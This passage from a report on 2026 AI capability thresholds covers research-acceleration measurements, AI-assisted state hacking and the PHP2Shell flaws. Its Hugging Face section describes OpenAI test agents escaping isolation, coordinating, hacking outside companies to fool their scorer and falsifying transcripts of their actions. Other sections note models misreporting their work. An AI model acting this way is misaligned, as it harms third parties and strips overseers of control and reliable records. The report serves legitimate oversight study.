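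Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview even though it came later, which suggests that a difference of four or five points on this test does not mean much. Model 2's lead over both is larger, but it is unclear how large that lead is in practice. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic did not give the model a broad range of general skills. Anthropic described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and as a smaller advance than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

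Both readings could be right. A company that builds a model for its own researchers has good reason to train it on their work, which could make it much better at that work than a general index implies. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders who judge the company's research ability from its products would therefore miss its strongest model.

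A score of 62.8% also does not mean that the model could do 62.8% of the staff's work. Research tasks depend on one another, so if the model fails at an essential step, a person still has to do it. Waiting for that person might then hold up the work the model does well.

Anthropic would have liked to give its more concrete tests more weight than it gave these results. In its August 2026 risk report, it still rated the risk from automated research "low". It was less confident in that rating than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of the report for security specialists, also identifies this drop in confidence as one of the main changes.

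METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that by February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### How OpenAI and Google rate their models

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, but not GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said only that Astra was the first such model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier. Mowshowitz found the rating unsurprising and gave OpenAI credit for admitting it.

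OpenAI uses dedicated tests to assess whether a model reaches the High level, which describes a very good research assistant, and reports further results as additional information. The tests in its 2025 safety report for GPT-5 included PaperBench and reproducing code changes that OpenAI engineers had made. In another test, the model had to diagnose problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. GPT-5 solved about 2% of them. This kind of test is unusually relevant because every question is a problem that a real research team needed to solve, and the answers were never public.

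Even so, a test result would be far from enough to justify the rating. A model could diagnose all of those delays and still be a poor assistant if it needed constant supervision or reported its work misleadingly. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A researcher who cannot trust a model's account has to check the work, which uses up some of the time saved. OpenAI also has evidence from its own staff's use of agents, which it described in *Research acceleration* (2026), published the day after the safety report.

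Google has used RE-Bench in judging whether its models reach its thresholds for AI research. In February 2026 it reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a forerunner of Gemini 4, scored 1.27 on average, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 1 matches the human reference solution, which METR considered a strong result in 2024, so both models beat that standard on average. Google still judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its thresholds. That is defensible, since seven self-contained problems cover only a small part of a research team's work. But with scores this high, RE-Bench can no longer show that a model is safely below the thresholds, as it could in 2024 when human experts beat the best agents, so Google needs stronger evidence for each later model.

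The ratings are hard to compare across companies because their thresholds differ. Even if OpenAI and Google agreed on what a model can do, it could meet OpenAI's threshold for a useful assistant but not Google's for replacing a whole team.

### Doing research and judging it

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, looking for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

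This result is more impressive than a high score on a replication test because the agents had to find the methods themselves. It still depended on being able to measure each failure. An agent with a reliable score can try many methods and keep the best without knowing beforehand which will succeed. The models in the study were also small, so each attempt took relatively little compute. With a frontier model, a company could run far fewer attempts, so choosing the right method at the start would matter more.

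Baig, Joren and Benton tested that kind of choice in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals, asked which proposal in each pair was better, and compared the answers with experts' judgements. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

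With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. The best result in August was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% need not mean that a model judges worse than chance. The gap between 60% and 77% is too large to be due to chance. The newer results also show no sign that models are getting better at judging proposals as they get better at carrying them out.

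The answer key records experts' opinions, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. The human figure of 77% shows that they disagree with one another fairly often. A model might have good reasons to prefer a different proposal, and only carrying out both projects would show whether it was right. That would be a better test, but a slow and expensive one. Until someone runs it, agreement with experts is a reasonable substitute, because an automated researcher would make these choices in the experts' place.

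The same model can thus be rated High for self-improvement and do no better than guessing on TASTE. These results are consistent, because an excellent research engineer whose manager picks the projects could have the same profile. They suggest that people will keep choosing the direction of research for some time after models do most of the work, unless experiments become so cheap that a company can try nearly everything. That seems unlikely to happen soon for frontier models, because large experiments are expensive.

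### Trials of AI help for programmers

The tests above measure what a model can do alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure how much AI helps a skilled person. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects and had spent an average of five years on their project. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

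Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they lost time checking and correcting what it wrote. The models are now long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about current AI. The more lasting finding is that experienced people misjudged even whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work.

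METR began a follow-up with newer models in August 2025. Programmers from the original trial took 18% less time on tasks when they used AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

However, METR does not take these results at face value. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February explains that some programmers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had withheld tasks for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made working without AI even less attractive.

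A trial understates the speed-up from AI if programmers leave out the tasks on which it helps. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the total time, but if the programmer leaves out the five tasks on which it helps, the trial finds no saving at all. Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks included in the trial. METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, and that recent models speed up experienced programmers materially.

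The other problem is that programmers now run several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks and each task takes as long as before, output triples but the time per task does not change. The trial measures the time from starting a task to finishing it, so it no longer captures what AI contributes. METR has since been changing the trial's design and exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' logs.

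## Incidents: state-backed attackers and AI systems acting outside their limits

An incident report can show that something has happened at least once under real conditions. If an AI agent has broken into a company without orders, for example, then agents are capable of it. But a report cannot show how often such things happen, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed or unreported. It also cannot show what would have happened without AI. Skilled hackers who used a model might have broken into the same networks without it, but taken longer or needed more people.

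### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

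The hackers deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

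If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle have run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 10–20% estimate also appears to leave out the labour of building the software that ran the campaign.

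Outside researchers doubted the estimate. Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica that some found it hard to believe attackers were getting so much more out of the model than legitimate users were. Others compared the model to hacking tools that have automated parts of attacks for decades. Goodin also questioned the value of so much automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's account was hard to check because the company published none of the technical traces that other companies could have looked for in their own networks, and it did not explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state.

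These objections to the percentage are reasonable, since only Anthropic has the logs and "tactical work" has no agreed unit, but they do less to weaken the case for a threshold. The hackers relied mostly on freely available tools, so Claude gave them labour rather than a new kind of attack. Labour is what a leading state lacks, and even half the claimed share would have saved a lot of it.

### Later reports of state use

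By 2026, security firms were finding operations that combined models from several developers. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that the firm Hunt.io discovered in June. The attackers used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to plan how to get past defences and to adapt existing attacks. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into a citizen complaint system in Afghanistan. They also attacked companies in Taiwan and financial firms on three continents.

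In October, the security firm VULONE reported that it had got into an attacker's server. According to its report, *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, a single operator ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems belonging to governments and companies.

Both accounts call the attackers Chinese or China-linked, which does not establish that they worked for the state. Security firms also benefit from alarming stories. But this evidence comes from the attackers' servers, whereas the 2025 case depended on a model developer's private logs. The use of DeepSeek also shows the limits of account bans. An attacker banned by Anthropic can switch to another company's model, and anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's main models.

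State-backed groups can still do a lot of damage with older methods. On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries warned that hackers linked to the Chinese government were stealing data from organisations around the world, including parts of America's critical infrastructure. The summary of their joint warning, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), attributes the thefts to automated scanning, networks of hijacked devices and manual work, and doesn't mention AI. The eight software flaws it lists have catalogue numbers from 2014 to 2023. A group that succeeds with flaws this old has little need for an AI model that finds new ones, at least against poorly maintained targets.

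### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test it later used on Astra. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that drove most of the attack and that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work on its own task in an isolated environment without internet access.

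OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May, when an agent left a note for others on a shared internal system. Two weeks later, an agent got onto the internet. By 4 July the agents were so active that the shared system crashed. Staff rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the agents' messages, and restarted the tests.

On 8 July the agents set up a new message board. The next day, one of them took control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that their owners had left exposed online, and by the following day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They spread to dozens of servers and obtained some private data. From 13 July, agents also returned to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a group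 of research computers.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of them.

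The agents were trying to pass their test, which included tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat that worked for every task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

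Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, and left without taking part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission, which that agent had no authority to give.

### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it announced that an AI-driven attacker had breached some of its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. They linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed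 its role the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July crash did not know how significant this was. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

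These dates matter for thresholds because a developer's plan for a dangerous model usually depends on the developer noticing when the model misbehaves. Here, the agents' activity was visible for almost two months, and people saw parts of it, but nobody with the power to stop the tests understood it in time.

### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI blamed both the models and its own precautions. Training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, and the agents kept going when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI had also left out protections that it includes in the versions customers use. Adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made the research model's agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in some comparisons, according to a test built after the incident. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would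 have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The claim about monitors is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning about this incident, so the monitors may do worse on incidents it hadn't studied, particularly with models that write down less of their reasoning.

METR's investigation is more independent but narrower. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR found no important removals beyond those it noted. METR did not try to confirm OpenAI's account.

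METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale. But investigations of this kind rely mainly on transcripts for evidence of what an agent did, and a more capable model might alter them in ways that investigators would miss.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators used the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped testing environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured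 its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Dozens of incidents show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, but they are not enough to calculate how often it occurs. That would require knowing how many test runs the companies carried out and how thoroughly they searched them. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent review, which would supply part of this information.

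### Whether the models had already reached Critical

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several policy experts thought the models had met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack. If so, OpenAI should have halted their development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the research model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several previously unknown flaws.

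Johnson also saw how OpenAI could dispute this. A model can meet the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind. The agents also broke into only a few companies' services, and exposed credentials helped them get into the most important one.

The incident better fits the threshold's other condition, which is a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. The agents devised a long attack from a goal that did not mention Hugging Face. But OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether Hugging Face counts as well defended and whether a method that combines familiar kinds of weakness counts as new, so the experts had a good case but not a conclusive one.

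OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. In August, it described the incident and the evidence about Astra as two separate developments. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the research model never received that rating. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the incident and that OpenAI has deactivated the research model. Deactivating it removes the immediate danger, but outsiders still have no explanation of why the research model was not rated Critical despite its part in the incident.

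A second complaint, which is harder to dismiss, concerns OpenAI's lower threshold, High, which already calls for checks on a model's behaviour in large-scale internal use. In February, critics accused OpenAI of skipping these checks for an earlier model. OpenAI replied that the checks applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The agents in July worked for days without supervision, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its reasoning monitors were not running on those tests.

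### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, in audits with AI models. They could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. News of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before the owners of millions of servers could patch them. Some large websites went offline as a precaution, and organisations around the world rushed to install the fixes.

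*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before they became public. The target was a decoy server, which security researchers leave exposed to watch attackers. Several more groups appeared to make attempts in the hours before the release. Amazon did not know how they had learned of the flaws, or whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system.

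By 26 October, one network of decoys had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. An independent set of decoys had recorded 35 successful attacks, but their owner had deliberately made them easy to exploit. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm it.

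Days later, on 29 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one firm had seen at least six successful attacks and that another, Dream, had uncovered a targeted campaign. The attackers in that campaign started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network, and narrowed it to 240 in four countries. They broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, and concentrated on those belonging to an organisation affiliated with the American government.

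Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group because of the language, tools and AI models involved. This is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can use a Chinese model, but an independent expert thought the campaign matched a group he already knew of. The role of AI is also uncertain. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports that the attackers had installed Claude Code and set up two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of their programs suggested that AI had helped write them, but Dream had no direct evidence of this and did not think the operation was fully autonomous.

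Ordinary websites fared much better. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 30 October that the flaws potentially affected more than 22.6 million exposed systems, but that no site running WordPress, the most popular website software, had been compromised. Attackers usually had to tailor the method to a particular system, and it was less reliable on busy servers than in a laboratory. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Attackers chain two flaws against exposed Palo Alto firewall management interfaces* (2026) still listed the attacks on firewalls as active on 26 November. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

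The quiet outcome does not prove that it had. Many organisations installed the fixes within hours because they were afraid, and nobody knows what attackers would have achieved if servers had stayed unprotected for a month.

### Who directed the AI, and how far harm lagged behind

| Case | Who directed the AI | What AI added | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hackers, who chose the targets and approved the main steps | Most of the routine labour, with frequent errors | A handful of break-ins |
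| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nobody, once OpenAI had set the test | Nearly all of the attack | Some private data, and deep access to one company's systems |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | Researchers looking for flaws to fix; perhaps also some attackers | The discovery of the flaws; unclear for the attacks | A few dozen confirmed break-ins by the end of October |

The espionage campaign is the most direct evidence that AI has helped a state-backed group, but the 2025 models needed constant checking. Ten months later, the agents at OpenAI needed much less help. A state with a model like OpenAI's research model could therefore probably give it a target and leave most of the work to it, though no report has shown a state doing this. The state would also need a lot of computing power, because OpenAI let its agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can.

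The agents had enough access to do much more harm to Hugging Face. The harm stayed limited partly because they were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI's usual protections might have prevented the attack, but a state that stole the model's weights would have no reason to apply those protections. The modest damage is therefore much less reassuring about what the same model could do for an attacker than about what these agents were trying to do.

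Within three days of the fixes for the PHP flaws, a capable group had broken into government-affiliated systems, while mass attacks on websites had still not appeared after nine days. The number of compromised websites is a good measure of the danger from ordinary criminals, but a state may care more about two particular servers than about a large number of blogs. It may also be willing to wait. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only left themselves a way to return.

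## Measurements of AI speeding up research inside AI companies

AI companies can observe their own research directly, whereas attackers hide how they use AI. A company knows how much code its staff produce, how much computing power they use and how capable each new model is, including models it never releases. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026, and in November it declared that it had met its threshold. Anthropic freely publishes figures such as lines of code, but these are only loosely related to the pace of AI progress. It keeps most of the more relevant figures secret, so outsiders rely heavily on what METR reported after seeing them.

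### The February risk report

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported it.

The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees, which Anthropic had turned to because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its tests. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative, a serious error when each person makes up 6% of the sample.

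METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which had concentrated on whether its models could fully automate research. AI could speed up research substantially well before that, which could also be dangerous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published the same month, set a threshold for this kind of acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed with only Anthropic's evidence to go on, but by the time of the review, METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about AI research in particular, since a company that had automated its own research could keep it secret. METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys and other measures that would reveal an acceleration earlier.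 Anthropic already had some of these, and METR noted in an updated review that the report drew on unpublished results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

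The 80% figure is even weaker evidence about speed. An engineer who spends as long instructing Claude and checking its work as they would have spent typing the code saves no time, even if Claude writes all of it.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. He assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. Under the square-root rule used earlier for labour and computing power,

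*gain in research output = √(gain in code) × √(gain in everything else)*

A researcher who produces eight times as much code, and no more of anything else, therefore gets about 2.8 times as much done.

Kwa found that needing ideas and experiments to go with the code makes surprisingly little difference, as long as people use their time well. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, a researcher who used to code for half the day could at most double both kinds of work, however fast the coding became, and would have no reason to write eight times as much code. Anthropic's engineers did write that much, which suggests that the extra code was worth something to them.

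The value of the extra code is harder to tell, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to about 2.1-fold. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, was more sceptical. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which would reduce the gain in research output to about 1.6-fold.

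Kwa replied that wordier code can't explain most of the recent growth in code per person, which was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the later models did not seem much wordier.

Code of little value is the more serious problem. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April, which reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the company did not gain four years of research from them.

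MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes similar evidence from outside the AI companies. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The study shows that the gap can be large, but it is a poor guide to the gap's size at Anthropic because, unlike commercial software, a research script that runs one useful experiment has done its job even if nobody releases it.

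Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though he stressed that others at METR disagreed. Overall AI progress speeds up much less than researchers do. By Kwa's calculation, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research and development about 1.8 times as fast, because research and development also needs computing power for experiments. If methods then improve 1.8 times as fast, while training compute keeps growing at its old rate and contributes equally, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. The volume of code is good evidence of a real speed-up, but it is not enough to establish a doubling.

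### Choosing the next step in research

*When AI builds itself* also reports Claude's results on a research task. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The task has a fixed goal and a reliable score, and models have long done best on tasks of this kind.

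Anthropic also tried to measure models' judgement. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

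Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the 64% figure does not show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The increase is more informative, but with 129 cases it is only slightly larger than chance would normally produce, and the judge may score ideas like its own more highly. Anthropic concluded that Claude still had large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

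### The two versions of the August report

In April, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling and concentrated in engineering. It was less dismissive in its second Risk Report, published in mid-August. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that research was twice as fast.

METR had access to the unredacted version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also had leading indicators, which are measures that change before the benchmark scores of new models do. METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that one of these implied an acceleration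 of 1.97.

The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could also have taken it to mean 1.3, well below the threshold of 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed its threshold by 15 July, even though METR thought it plausible that it had. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the initial speed-up in 2025, but believed that its models had since become a key reason why the faster progress continued.

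### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger effort to measure the acceleration. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes detailed measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

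METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mainly to analyse data. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during or before this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so the assessment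 can't show whether safety research got a fair share of the speedup.

### How METR measured the slope

METR's main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, chosen to best predict the models' scores. Old and new models can then be compared even if they were tested on few of the same benchmarks.

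METR placed each model on a chart according to its AECI score and its date. It dated an unreleased model by the day on which most Anthropic employees could start using it. It then compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

*acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before*

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The later line rises by about 29 points a year, according to a commenter's reading of the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. Anthropic therefore made almost as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

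Mowshowitz puts an earlier estimate, from one of Anthropic's safety reports, at about 1.7, and attributes the increase to 1.9 to newer unreleased models. Those models continue along the steeper line. This makes it much harder to argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos Preview and otherwise progressed at its old rate, as someone could if they looked only at released models.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks. These assumptions matter because ability has no natural unit. Ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom only if the index spaces easy and hard tasks correctly. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Newer models also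 get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer tasks for placing them on the scale.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so a comparison with them could understate its recent progress. This second explanation would also count against the suspicion that Anthropic's speed-up is merely better preparation for tests, but the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

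The estimated acceleration also depends on the shape assumed for the trend. In its own work on whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI compares a single straight line with a line that bends once, separate lines for reasoning models and others, and several kinds of curve. METR's main result assumes a bend. dprkay tried adding a sudden jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a steeper line, which also fit the chart well and gave a smaller acceleration.

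| How the trend was fitted | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump and then a steeper line | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay before the line steepens | 1.69 |

All of these figures are above 1, so progress very probably did speed up. They are much less useful for deciding whether Anthropic's pace had doubled, because a few additional models can move the estimate by 0.2, which is too much to distinguish 1.9 from 2.0. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. If so, a single line through the whole year would understate the current pace.

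### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. An acceleration of 1.9 times adds 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7.

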